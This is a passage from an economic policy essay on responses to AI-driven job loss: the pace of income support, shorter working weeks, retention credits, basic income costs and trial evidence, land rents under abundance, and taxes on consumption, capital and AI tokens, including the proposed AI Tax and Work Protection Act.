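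Total consumption therefore doesn't have to collapse when the labour share falls. But the output that households don't buy has grown from 35 to 56, and companies would have to buy most of it as data centres, robots and other equipment, unless governments or foreigners did. This happens in Korinek and Suh's model of full automation, where machines produce more machines and output grows while wages collapse. Mass unemployment can coexist with record output as long as investment keeps pace. If companies lost confidence and cut investment, the economy could fall into the kind of slump that Chen describes.

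Income support protects against that slump, and Chen's simulations suggest that its speed matters as much as its size. With rapid AI progress, a 10% transfer rate introduced within six months keeps the labour share above 40%, while a 3% rate introduced after more than two years leaves it to fall by more than 40%. Chen estimates that existing unemployment insurance responds within about six months, new transfer programmes take one to three years, and retraining and shorter working weeks take three to ten. In Korinek and Suh's aggressive scenario, wages collapse after about three years, so only existing programmes would be sure to respond in time.

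### The 32-hour week

OpenAI proposes trials of a 32-hour week at full pay, on the condition that output does not fall. Many offices can meet that condition. In a British trial in 2022, 61 companies with about 2,900 employees cut hours for six months without cutting pay, and 56 of them continued afterwards. But the companies had volunteered, and a firm that expects to fail has little reason to volunteer. The trial also tested what staff can do when their employer needs them, so it offers no evidence about employers who need fewer staff.

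The condition also limits what the policy can do for people without jobs. If 100 employees produce as much in 32 hours as they used to in 40, the employer has no reason to hire anyone else. Existing staff gain a day off, which is a good way to share the benefits of tool AI. If output did fall by a fifth, the employer would need 25 more people to make it up, and its wage bill would rise by a quarter.

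Chen lists a shorter week as a way to spread the available work across more people. This could work under partial automation, but someone must pay for it. If hours fall by a fifth and hourly pay stays the same, each worker loses a fifth of their pay. If employers keep weekly pay the same, an hour of human work becomes 25% more expensive, which makes AI more attractive for every task it can do. The government could pay the difference instead, but its bill would grow with the number of people whose work AI had taken over.

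Under full automation, the gap would be too large to close this way. If compute could do the work for $5 an hour, an employer paying $20 would already save money by replacing the worker, and a 32-hour week at full pay would raise the hourly cost to $25.

A widespread shorter week would also make unemployment triggers less reliable. By design, fewer people would lose their jobs as demand for work fell, so the unemployment rate meant to trigger other support would stay low.

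### Tax credits for keeping staff

Anthropic proposes multi-year tax credits for companies that adopt AI and move their workers into substantially different roles instead of dismissing them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wants wage-linked incentives for companies that keep and train staff. Amodei argues that governments should "readily accept the costs and market inefficiencies" of such measures because AI productivity gains are likely to offset them.

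A credit for keeping workers is inefficient mainly because the government also pays for jobs that were never at risk. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees would dismiss 50 of them, and a credit of $5,000 a year for each person it keeps persuades it to keep everyone. The credit costs $5 million a year and saves 50 jobs, which is $100,000 per job. Anthropic's version would waste less because it covers only people who move to a different role, but it gives companies a reason to rename existing jobs. Anthropic mentions non-compliance and fraud as problems to solve, and cites evidence that such subsidies preserve jobs in a shock but can prop up unproductive firms.

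A credit for keeping staff also does nothing about new companies that never had staff to keep. A subsidised insurer could keep all 5,000 of its clerks and still lose its business to a start-up with 20. Amodei expects companies that are slow to adopt AI to lose business this way. Beginners, the subject of his best-known forecast, have no job to keep, so a credit for hiring them, which Chen includes, would help them more.

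As AI improves, a retention credit must grow to cover the gap between a worker's pay and the cost of the AI that could replace them. If a clerk costs $60,000 a year and the compute to replace them costs $10,000, a company needs a credit of about $50,000 a year to keep them willingly. At that price, the government might as well pay the clerk directly (see the next section). Retention credits are most useful early on, when AI is only slightly cheaper than people and a small payment can persuade a company to keep a worker.

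### Rules on the pace of job loss

If retraining and job matching can't restore full employment, Anthropic wants governments to consider how fast firms roll out AI. Once disruption reaches the second tier of its framework, Anthropic would support regulations and incentives for firms that "manage the pace of displacement", even though it earns more when its customers automate faster. The framework describes one such incentive, the retention credit, but doesn't specify what the regulations would require.

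The economic theory that Anthropic cites assumes that people take time to change occupations. In Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi's work, displaced workers also cannot borrow much against their future wages, so they have to cut their spending sharply in the meantime. Firms ignore this hardship when they decide when to automate. As a result, automation happens too fast even if economic efficiency is the only goal, and a government that cannot support these workers well enough does better to slow it. Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo, who also wrote *We Won't be Missed*, reach a similar conclusion and favour taxes on the new technology that the government would gradually remove.

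A slower rollout can reduce dismissals. Suppose an occupation employs one million people, and 80,000 retire or leave for other jobs each year. If firms stop needing half the workforce within a year, they must dismiss 420,000 people. If the same change takes six years, 480,000 people leave voluntarily and firms dismiss only 20,000. However, customers wait several years for the full savings.

This argument assumes that displaced workers can move to occupations that still need people. If AI can do nearly everything, slower automation only delays their loss of income. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz cover this case in the third work that Anthropic cites. They argue that steering technology in workers' favour is more valuable when the safety net is weak. As technology reduces the value of labour, steering at first becomes more valuable, but past a certain point its value falls and redistribution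 becomes the better policy.

Anthropic thinks that any rules must apply to every firm, since one that slows down alone "simply cedes the market to those that do not". That is a good reason for regulation, but any company in a race can also use it to justify not slowing down until the rules exist. Anthropic would support the rules at about 10% unemployment, but in the example above, 15 million people have already lost their jobs by the time the rate reaches 7.5%. Rules on pace are most useful before the layoffs, when there is the least statistical evidence for adopting them.

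Amodei's call in November to slow AI down is about safety, not jobs. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) include cyberattacks, biological weapons and the loss of control over AI systems. His five principles for legislation are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve AI, and a managed pace at the frontier. These principles concern how companies develop new models, so they would not stop a bank from replacing its clerks with a model already on sale.

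Slower development would still delay job losses a little, because more capable models would arrive later. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the essay, Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help improve the next one, and Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait. Anthropic has also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Even if a 90-day wait delayed all AI progress by 90 days, the delay would be shorter than the time METR's time horizon takes to double.

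A week after the essay, Amodei did say that employment risks could affect how fast companies deploy AI in the United States, though he opposed a unilateral pause by the American industry (EconoTimes, *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace*, 2026). Anthropic's formal proposals keep jobs and deployment speed separate. The company wants governments to have the legal power to block or deter the release of a dangerous model because of risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or automated AI research, but not because of job loss.

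## Cash transfers and basic income

If people still lack work despite training, longer benefits and a slower rollout, a government can send them money. A basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Recipients don't have to hold a job, look for one or prove that they lost one to AI, so the policy could in principle still work under full automation. Growiec and colleagues note that no country has adopted one permanently. The usual objections, that it costs too much and that people would stop working, both change a good deal as AI becomes more capable.

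### The cost of $12,000 for every adult

The standard American basic income proposal pays each adult $1,000 a month, or $12,000 a year. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Populations in All Age Groups Growing in the South* (2026), the country had 341.8 million residents in July 2025, of whom 72.0 million were under 18. Paying the other 269.8 million, all adults, would cost $3.24 trillion a year. The Republican members of Congress's Joint Economic Committee (JEC Republicans, 2026) put GDP at an annual rate of $33.01 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, so the program would cost 9.8% of GDP.

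CBO (2026), the budget office of the US Congress, projects federal revenue of $5.6 trillion this year and a deficit of $1.9 trillion. The basic income would equal 58% of that revenue. Borrowing the whole sum would raise the deficit from 5.8% of GDP to nearly 16%. Leaving out people aged 65 and over, most of whom already receive a state pension, would cut the cost to $2.46 trillion. The net cost would be lower because some recipients would pay more in extra tax than they received, but the government would still have to raise the full amount.

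Despite the high total cost, the payment is small, replacing only a fifth of a $60,000 salary. With wages at about 60% of national income, a basic income of this size would replace roughly a sixth of the country's pay. It would greatly help people who still earn wages, but it would be a poor substitute for those wages.

### How productive AI would have to be

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, asks how productive AI must become before the income it generates could pay for a basic income. The answer depends heavily on the public capture rate, the share of AI-generated capital income that the state actually collects, by tax or ownership. Nayebi's threshold is

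γ* = [ b / (Θ × (1 − c) × α^(1−ρ) × A^ρ × k^ρ) ]^σ

- γ* (gamma) is the threshold. It measures how productive AI must be on automated tasks, where 1 is the level of automation before AI.
- b is the payment as a share of GDP. Nayebi uses 0.11, which is what $12,000 per adult cost relative to GDP in 2024.
- Θ (capital theta) is the public capture rate. The starting value is 0.145, the effective federal tax rate on company profits.
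- c is the share of AI revenue that goes on running costs such as computing, energy and safety. Nayebi sets it at 0.60, using outside estimates of OpenAI's margins.
- α (alpha) is the share of tasks that machines can do, here 0.42.
- A is the general level of productivity, about 1.07 on a scale where 2017 is 1.
- k is the stock of capital divided by annual output, about 3.3.
- σ (sigma) is the ease with which the economy can swap automated tasks for human ones. At 0.66, production needs both. ρ (rho) is (σ − 1)/σ, or about −0.52.

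With these values, the three terms after (1 − c) multiply to about 0.14, which is the share of income that automated tasks earn before AI improves them. The state keeps 14.5% of the 40% left after running costs, or 5.8% of that income. That brings in 0.8% of GDP, but the payment costs 11%, about 13.5 times as much. Raising 13.5 to the power of 0.66 gives 5.6, so AI would have to be 5.6 times as productive on automated tasks as automation was before AI.

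| Payment, share of GDP | Public capture rate | Productivity threshold | AI capital income the state would need to draw on, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 14.5% | 5.6 | 190% |
| 11% | 33% | 3.2 | 83% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 3.3 | 86% |
| 5% | 33% | 1.9 | 38% |

The last column divides the payment by the share of capital income that the state keeps after running costs. In the first row, the owners of AI would have to earn almost twice the country's entire income, which is impossible. This happens because the formula holds the ratio of capital to output fixed while γ rises, so the owners' calculated share can exceed 100%. The production function behind the formula is also flawed because, with a negative ρ, a higher γ raises the owners' share of output but lowers output itself, whereas better AI should increase output. The thresholds are therefore a poor guide to how far AI has to advance.

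The budget arithmetic survives, and it sets a much harder limit than the 5.6 suggests. If every dollar of American income went to the owners of AI, a state that captured 14.5% after running costs could pay out 5.8% of GDP, or about $7,100 per adult. Neither better AI nor automating every task would raise that share. At a capture rate of one third, the ceiling would be 13.2% of GDP, or about $16,100. Nayebi also calculates thresholds for the headline company tax rates of several countries. By the same arithmetic, the rates in Singapore, Sweden and Norway are too low to pay for the 11%, and Japan's 29.7% would be just enough if owners received 93% of national income.

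The assumption about running costs is probably too pessimistic. Much of what an AI company spends on computing becomes income for the owners of chips and data centres, whom the state can also tax. If c were zero, a capture rate of 14.5% would require owners to receive 76% of national income, which is high but possible. However, the formula is too optimistic in treating all the tax that companies pay today as available for the basic income, because that tax already funds other spending.

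Nayebi calls the model a stress test rather than a forecast. It assumes that machines can do a fixed 42% of tasks, so it models partial automation. It also fixes the share of output that the country saves and the list of human jobs, so AI creates no new jobs.

### Who pays, and how fast the payment grows

Giving everybody the same sum leaves the gap between rich and poor as wide as before. Growiec and colleagues conclude that a basic income has little effect on inequality by itself, and that its effect depends on who pays for it. Suppose nine workers earn $40,000 each and one owner receives $240,000 from capital, so wages make up 60% of all income. The government pays each of the ten people $12,000 and raises the $120,000 in one of three ways.

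| Source of the money | Tax rate needed | Each worker ends up with | The owner ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | 33% | $38,667 | $252,000 |
| Tax on all income | 20% | $44,000 | $204,000 |
| Tax on capital income | 50% | $52,000 | $132,000 |

With a wage tax, the workers pay for the owner's basic income and end up poorer than before. If automation halved their wages, the tax rate would have to double to 67% to fund the same payments. A basic income that relied on wage taxes would fail as automation advanced, even if it had worked well before. A tax on capital would raise more as owners' incomes grew, provided they did not move their capital abroad.

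The payment also has to keep up with the economy. Growiec and colleagues warn that a fixed sum would quickly become irrelevant. A $12,000 payment that would have cost 11% of GDP in 2024 would cost 9.8% today, partly because of inflation, and faster growth would speed up the decline. The table shows what a fixed $12,000 would amount to if the number of adults and the price level stayed the same.

| Annual growth | Share of GDP now | After 10 years | After 20 years |
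|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, the economists' median forecast for 2030 | 9.8% | 7.7% | 6.0% |
| 10%, in the scenario that Amodei described in 2025 | 9.8% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| 18%, in Korinek and Suh's model of full automation | 9.8% | 1.9% | 0.4% |

Recipients would fall behind everyone who owned capital, though they would not become poorer in absolute terms. Capital owners would outbid them in any market where the two groups competed. At 10% growth, GDP per adult would rise from about $122,000 to $823,000 in twenty years, while the basic income stayed at $12,000. If the law fixed the amount in dollars and prices rose by 2% a year, the payment would also lose a third of its purchasing power over the same period.

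Tying the payment to GDP would solve this in the long run. At 10% growth, the payment would pass $31,000 after ten years and $60,000 after seventeen. But in Korinek and Suh's fastest simulation, wages collapse after about three years, when the payment would have reached only about $16,000. Indexing the payment to GDP would therefore not be enough on its own, because people would be worst off in the first years after they lost their wages.

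Linking the payment to capital income, which Growiec and colleagues favour, would work better because the payment would rise as income shifted from workers to owners. In Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, a payment that would have been $12,000 without AI would be $15,840 if linked to GDP and $21,720 if linked to capital income. However, profits fall sharply in recessions, so the law would also need to set a minimum payment, and the government would sometimes have to borrow to pay it. Dividends from a public fund would be linked to capital income automatically.

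### What the trials found

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, backed the largest American trial of a guaranteed income. OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million that participants received, according to *Eva Vivalt leads extensive basic income study* (University of Toronto Department of Economics). The non-profit OpenResearch ran the trial in Illinois and Texas from November 2020 to October 2023. It chose 1,000 people at random to receive $1,000 a month and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month, according to University of Chicago Urban Labs. All participants were between 21 and 40 and had household incomes of no more than three times the poverty line. Their household incomes averaged $29,000, so $1,000 a month raised a typical household's income by about 40%.

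Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that recipients worked somewhat less and did not seem to replace that work with other productive activities. In the revised paper, recipients' income excluding the transfers was about $2,000 a year lower than the comparison group's, a drop of about 18 cents for each extra dollar they received. The first version put the difference at $1,500.

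Results differed by age. *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School*, from the left-leaning think tank CBPP, reports that people in their twenties worked almost two hours less a week and that extra time in education made up for most of the difference. However, the trial found no significant increase in degrees over its three years. Among those aged 30 to 40, the study detected no effect on employment. Miller's *New Research* also reports some evidence that recipients came to regard work as more important, which is hard to reconcile with the fear that free money destroys the wish to work.

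The benefits beyond spending were disappointing. Recipients were happier than the comparison group only in the first year. A companion paper quoted in The Editors' *How “Effective” Is Guaranteed Income?* found no improvement in physical health and only a brief one in mental health. Its estimates were precise enough to rule out even very small gains in physical health.

Other American trials have been shorter and smaller. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute count at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. That is about $12,000 per person in total, or one year of the standard basic income. Thirty assigned people at random and published results on jobs, and on average the money raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points. Only four of the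 thirty gave money to 500 people or more, and small trials can easily miss or exaggerate an effect of a few points.

The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) concludes from more than 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment. Its evidence includes participants' own accounts and studies without random assignment. Participants cannot tell whether they would have found a job without the money, particularly as employers were hiring quickly after the pandemic. The OpenResearch trial deserves more weight because it was large, randomized and three years long. Overall, the evidence supports a modest effect on work, which could be positive or negative for small, short-term payments and is probably negative for larger, longer-term ones.

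### Trials in an economy that still has jobs

These trials were designed to test whether people work less when they receive money, a question that matters less as jobs disappear. In the OpenResearch trial, 58% of participants had a job at the start, according to Pathways to Work, a US government evidence review. Most of the others could look for one in a fairly normal labour market. Recipients added the cash to their wages or used it to choose between jobs. Nobody has tested how people live on $1,000 a month when they have no wage and no prospect of one.

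The trial also differs from a permanent national income because its payments had an end date. Giving up a career for them would have been reckless, so a permanent income might reduce work more. A thousand recipients spread across two states could not push up local rents or wages, but 270 million could. Donors funded the trial, so no participant paid the tax that a national scheme would need. The participants had low incomes and were under 41, while Amodei's forecast is partly about graduates who expected to earn much more.

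The trials are still useful for judging policies under tool AI and partial automation, when the economy needs people's work. If each of the 163 million Americans with a job earned $2,000 a year less because of a basic income, the loss would be about $330 billion, or 1% of GDP. That is probably too high, since $1,000 a month would make less difference to someone on a good salary. A loss of that size is affordable, but under partial automation people could cut their hours in work such as nursing, where a shortage of labor would limit production and each lost hour would reduce output more.

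The strongest economic objection to a basic income is that output would fall if some people stopped working. That objection is weakest under the full automation that AI developers forecast, because machines could do the work of anyone who stopped and almost no output would be lost.

The trials also showed that payments can reach people reliably without a caseworker. Recipients spent more on ordinary goods and services and, to a lesser extent, on durable goods and education. But if $1,000 a month did not make people lastingly happier or healthier when most of them could work, there is little reason to expect it to make up for losing work altogether. Chan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion.

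### Universal high income and the things that stay scarce

Elon Musk, whose companies build AI models and robots, told the British prime minister in November 2023 that AI would bring a "universal high income" rather than a basic one. He has since suggested that money will eventually stop mattering, in which case people would not need the income.

A high income for everyone is arithmetically possible if growth is fast enough. Paying each American adult $60,000 a year would take $16.2 trillion today, or 49% of GDP. If the economy grew fivefold, the same payment would take 9.8% of GDP, the share that the standard basic income would take today. Growing that much would take seventeen years at 10% a year and about ten at 18%. Growth would make the payment affordable, but somebody would still have to collect the money from the owners of capital. Musk's phrase "universal high income" describes the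 result but not how to achieve it.

The claim that money will stop mattering assumes that everything becomes cheap. AI and robots can make software, clothes and perhaps medical care much cheaper, but they can't make more land in central London. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with goods that automation makes cheaper and one good in fixed supply, such as land. The economy has a given amount of basic resources. Some go into producing the automated goods, and households consume the rest directly. The total rent on the scarce good is

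rent = (β/γ) × (M − E)

Here M is total basic resources, E is household spending on automated goods, and β/γ is household spending on the scarce good per dollar of resources consumed directly. Song's γ measures a preference and is unrelated to Nayebi's threshold. Automation raises rents only if total spending on automated goods falls, which depends on how much more people buy when prices drop. Suppose M is 100, β/γ is 1, and automated goods become ten times cheaper.

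| Households then buy | Spending on automated goods | Rent on the scarce good |
|---|---|---|
| The original amount, at the original price | 60 | 40 |
| 3 times as much | 18 | 82 |
| 10 times as much | 60 | 40 |
| 15 times as much | 90 | 10 |

If people soon have enough of the cheap goods, as they do with food, they use the savings to bid for homes, and rents double. If they keep finding new uses for AI, rents stay flat or fall. Trammell and Patel, whom Growiec and colleagues cite, put natural resources at less than 5% of income and find that the share has been fairly flat, which is mildly reassuring evidence that cheap goods need not make land ruinously expensive. But in every row of the table, the scarce good still has a price that people without money can't pay.

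Even a moderate rise in rent could cancel what a tenant gains when other things become cheaper. A tenant who lives on $1,000 a month might spend $700 on rent and $300 on everything else. If everything else became free, the tenant would save $300, but a 43% increase in rent would offset that saving. A homeowner would keep all of it.

Song's model also shows why equal payments would not lead to equal housing. Each person's share of housing is a weighted average of their share of spending power and their share of the land. If the two weights are equal, a person with average spending power and no land gets half the average amount of housing, because landowners use the rents they collect to outbid other people. A basic income would raise a person's share of spending power but leave their share of the land unchanged.

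The model assumes that the supply of the scarce good is fixed, which is true of land in a particular place but less true of housing. Cheap robotic construction could add many homes if planning rules allowed taller buildings. Letting people build would therefore help recipients of a future basic income as much as many increases in the payment would. The supply of some other goods, such as sea views or a particular human teacher's time, can't be increased this way. Musk is right that a given sum would buy more of most things, which makes a modest basic income more generous than it looks, but income would still matter.

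### Payments for everyone or for people who need them

While most adults still have wages, there is a strong case for targeting payments at people who lose their jobs. Paying $30,000 a year to each of the 27 million or so extra unemployed people at the top of Amodei's range would cost about $810 billion, or 2.5% of GDP. Each person would receive two and a half times the standard basic income, at a quarter of the total cost. Nayebi's figures show the same advantage, with a much lower threshold for a payment of 5% of GDP than for one of 11%.

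Part of the apparent saving from targeting is an accounting effect. If the government pays everyone $12,000 and adds a 25% tax on earnings, someone who earns $20,000 pays $5,000 in extra tax and is $7,000 better off. A targeted benefit that starts at $12,000 and shrinks by 25 cents for each dollar earned would also leave that person $7,000 better off. Under both schemes, the gain disappears at earnings of $48,000. The universal version moves far more money through the treasury but leaves people on low pay in the same position.

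Targeting saves much money only when support shrinks faster as people earn more, or when it excludes people by some other test. If the benefit shrinks by 50 cents per dollar earned, a person who takes a part-time job keeps only half the pay, before other taxes. This discourages work under partial automation, when the remaining human jobs need filling. A test based on job loss misses many of the same people as an unemployment trigger, such as those who have stopped looking for work. Targeting also delays payment, because an office has to check each claim first. A universal payment goes out without that check, and the tax system later recovers it from people who didn't need it.

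Targeting a basic income saves less as automation advances. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, excluding the 8% or so of Americans who still have paid work by 2036–37 would save at most 8% of the program's cost, and officials would have to check everyone's employment to identify them. Requiring people to look for work or protecting their incentive to find it would be pointless. The people who didn't need the payment would be those with large capital holdings, and the simplest way to exclude them is to tax their capital income.

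A government could start with generous payments to people who lose work, and pass a law that extends them to everyone if the share of 25-to-54-year-olds with a job falls below a set level. The same law would have to link the payment to capital income, because a fixed sum would lose its value over time. The government could not afford any of this at a capture rate near 15%, so the tax changes would have to come first.

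## Taxes on tokens, compute, robots and capital

Governments have to pay for support to people who lose their wages out of a tax system that depends on wages. In the ten months to July 2026, individual income taxes brought in 53% of American federal revenue, social insurance taxes, which employers and workers pay on wages, brought in 34%, and corporate income tax brought in 6.5%, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026). Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, trace about a fifth of individual income tax to business and investment income, and estimate that about three quarters of federal revenue comes from labour.

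### Revenue when wages stop growing

Suppose a company replaces a clerk who earns $60,000 with AI that costs $10,000 a year. The government loses about $14,200 a year: $9,200 in payroll taxes, counting the employer's half, and $5,000 in income tax. The company saves about $54,600, including its half of the payroll taxes. If it keeps the saving as profit and pays the full 21% federal corporate rate, the government recovers about $11,500. At the 14.5% effective rate that Nayebi uses, it recovers about $7,900. If competitors force the company to pass the saving on to customers, corporate tax recovers nothing. The treasury's loss from automation therefore depends heavily on how well a country taxes profits.

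Federal revenue is about 17% of GDP. If three quarters of it comes from labour, which earns about 60% of national income, the government takes roughly 21% of what workers earn and 11% of all other income. In the extreme 2030 scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled for Anthropic, those rates would raise 15.4% of GDP. The government would still collect about a fifth more money than without AI, because the economy would be larger, but it would have far more people to support. If labour's share of income fell to zero, the same rates would raise about 11% of GDP.

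Raising tax rates on wages would not solve the problem. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages could ever raise, as a share of output:

maximum revenue = L / (1 + ε × L)

L is the labour share, and ε (epsilon) measures how much people cut their hours when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, a wage tax can raise at most 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, 37% when it is 45%, and under 10% when it is 10%. American governments at all levels now collect about 25% of GDP. A wage tax could not raise that much if the labour share fell below about 29%, and at that share it would have to take seven eighths of every wage.

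The think tank ITIF rejects the premise in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*. It is probably right about tool AI, since people keep a stable share of income in economic models where they remain essential. A government preparing for the AI developers' forecasts would need other sources of money, and most proposals draw on five.

| Tax on | Who pays it | How to avoid it | Revenue as automation advances |
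|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Sellers, who add it to their prices | Hide sales, or make things at home | Steady with tool AI; lags behind GDP once most income goes to owners, who save more |
| Tokens | Companies that sell or run AI models | Run free models privately, or understate prices | Small with tool AI; rises under partial automation; may fade under full automation |
| Compute | Owners of chips and data centres | Build in another country | Modest with tool AI; very large under full automation |
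| Robots | Owners of robots | Redesign the machine so that it no longer counts | Close to nothing until robots are common; then large |
| Capital income | Companies and shareholders | Hold shares without selling, or move profits abroad | Grows whenever the capital share grows |

### Consumption first, capital later

Korinek and Lockwood recommend that governments move from taxing wages to taxing consumption as AI takes over work, while people still buy most of what the economy produces. They recommend taxing capital heavily only when AI systems start to use most output for their own expansion, leaving little for people to buy.

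The case for consumption taxes is that they reach owners of capital without making saving less attractive. People can spend only what they earn or already own, so a constant 25% tax on spending takes as much as a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth. Suppose an owner has $100 and can earn 10% by investing it for a year. With the consumption tax, the money buys $80 worth of goods now or $88 worth next year, so waiting still earns 10%. With a 50% tax on capital income instead, it buys $100 worth now or $105 worth next year, so waiting earns only 5% and the owner has less reason to pay for new machines.

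A consumption tax is also hard to escape by moving a data centre, because it depends on where the customer lives. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax, which businesses reclaim on their own purchases so that it falls only on final customers. The United States has only state sales taxes. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that raising all American tax revenue from consumption would take a rate of about 37.5%, because consumption is about two thirds of income.

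That rate would have to rise if income shifted to people who save more of it. If workers spend 85% of their income and owners 35%, as in the earlier example, consumption in Anthropic's extreme scenario is 58% of GDP and the rate needed is 43%. If owners received all income, the rate needed would be 71%, although government payments to everyone else would increase spending and lower the rate. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that evasion, administrative costs and people doing more for themselves would limit such high rates, and they accept a tax on capital income as a supplement when consumption taxes reach their limit.

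Consumption taxes also take a larger share of income from the poor, but equal cash payments would more than reverse that, and a government could also tax each person's income minus their savings at progressive rates. Timing is a harder problem, because a founder who spends little of a fortune and reinvests the rest would pay little tax for decades, while people without wages need the money at once.

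Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, thinks the switch to consumption taxes would be easier than Korinek and Lockwood fear, because so many countries already rely on these taxes. He worries more about the workers. He doubts that a large basic income would help societies adjust healthily, and would rather spend the revenue on negative tax rates that top up earnings from low-paid work. That could work under partial automation, but under full automation it would come close to the job guarantee described earlier.

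### The token-tax bill

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* would fund jobs by taxing tokens, the small units of text or data that AI models process (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 1 September 2026). Representative Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 6 August 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026). The legislation tracker PRIA lists one more sponsor and no votes (PRIA, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

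Under the bill, companies that develop large AI models or sell access to them would owe 2% of the market value of the tokens they process or 3% of their revenue from AI services, including some deals with affiliated companies, whichever is larger. Because of the token calculation, a company that runs its own model internally and sells nothing would still owe tax. PRIA reports that the bill excludes some research and non-profit uses.

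Both rates would rise with unemployment once it passed 5%. The bill uses U-4, which counts the unemployed plus people who have given up looking because they think there is no work for them. This is better than the official rate, but U-4 drops people who last looked for work more than a year ago. In the earlier example of 15 million lost jobs, U-4 would rise to 12.9% if the 10 million who stopped looking all blamed a lack of jobs, then fall towards 7.5% within about a year if nobody found work. The tax rate would fall with it, although just as many people would need help.

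All the money would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. It would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and non-profits to hire people for work such as child care, elder care and house building. The jobs would provide at least 30 hours of work a week, health insurance and paid leave, and a person would have to do the main duties. Up to 20% of the fund could pay for training.

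At the starting rate of 3%, every $100 billion of AI sales would raise $3 billion, enough to pay for about 58,000 jobs at $52,000 a year, the wage in the job guarantee discussed earlier. Employing ten million people at that wage would take $17 trillion of AI sales, more than half of American GDP. At 10%, a rate that the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo has said the company would accept on its own token use, it would still take $5.2 trillion. The bill's rates would therefore have to rise steeply before the programme could cover unemployment in Amodei's range.

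Casar wrote in The American Prospect that companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers, and that the tax should both slow job losses and pay for a jobs programme. These two aims conflict, because a tax that stopped companies from automating would raise no money. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments should match each tax to a specific harm and objective. At its opening rates, the token tax would raise revenue but do little to slow job losses, because it would add only $200 to $300 to the $10,000 cost of the AI that replaces the clerk, while dismissing the clerk saves the company about $4,600 in payroll tax.

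### What falling prices do to a token tax

Serena Booth, a computer scientist who supports the bill, argues in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) that the tax adjusts itself, raising little if Silicon Valley is wrong about job losses and raising money the country will need if it is right. But the revenue depends on how much companies spend on AI, which is not the same as how many people AI replaces.

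Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The next table applies that rate to a piece of AI work that costs $10 today, assuming the work always takes the same number of tokens. It compares a 2% tax with a fixed charge, both of which start at 20 cents.

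| | Price of the work | 2% tax | Fixed charge as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $10.00 | 20 cents | 2% |
| After 1 year | 77 cents | 1.5 cents | 26% |
| After 2 years | 6 cents | 0.1 cents | 338% |
| After 3 years | 0.5 cents | Under 0.01 cents | About 4,400% |

A percentage tax keeps raising the same revenue only if people use 13 times as much AI each year, or buy better and more expensive AI. A fixed charge per token becomes almost a ban within a few years. It would also encourage developers to redefine the token, since each one decides how much text a token holds. The bill's percentage tax is safer, but it could raise very little money from AI that had replaced a great many people.

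Growiec and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the long run through different reasoning. They find that a token tax can reduce inequality more than a general capital tax at first, because ownership of AI software is more concentrated than ownership of other capital. The effect fades as income moves from abundant software to scarce chips and robots. This pattern appears in the example from the section on wages and profits, where AI can replace people (ω = 0.5) and software and physical capital are both essential.

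| Amount of AI software | People's share of income | AI software's share | Physical capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 units | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| 1 unit | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 100 units, same stock of machines | 0.3% | 3% | 97% |
| 100 units, machines grow as fast as cognitive work | 4.5% | 45.5% | 50% |

A 10% tax on software income would raise 0.7% of output at first, then 2.5%, then 0.3%. In the last row, however, the tax would still raise over 4%, and Growiec and colleagues expect that case in the long run. Their claim that a token tax becomes irrelevant is therefore too strong even within their own framework. The claim is more convincing for a period in which AI improves much faster than anyone can build hardware.

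A real token tax would also fade more slowly than the one in the model. The price of a token has to cover the rent on the chips that produced it, so the tax would also collect some of the income from the hardware. It would collect nothing from robots that run their own software without buying tokens.

Avoidance is a more immediate problem. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a seller to charge the tax. The bill would tax the company that deploys such a model, but only if an official proves that the company uses it to cut workforce costs. Growiec and colleagues add that AI companies can manipulate the price of AI more easily than owners can manipulate the rent on capital. For example, a company might sell a cheap model along with an expensive consulting contract.

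Korinek and Lockwood would instead tax consumers' use of chatbots and exempt business use. Without the exemption, a company that used AI to make parts would pay the tax, and so would a customer that used AI to assemble them, with no refund at either stage. The exemption makes sense for raising money efficiently, but it would also cover an insurer that replaced its clerks with AI. Token-tax supporters who want to discourage layoffs and economists who want an efficient tax are therefore asking for nearly opposite designs.

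### Compute, electricity and robots

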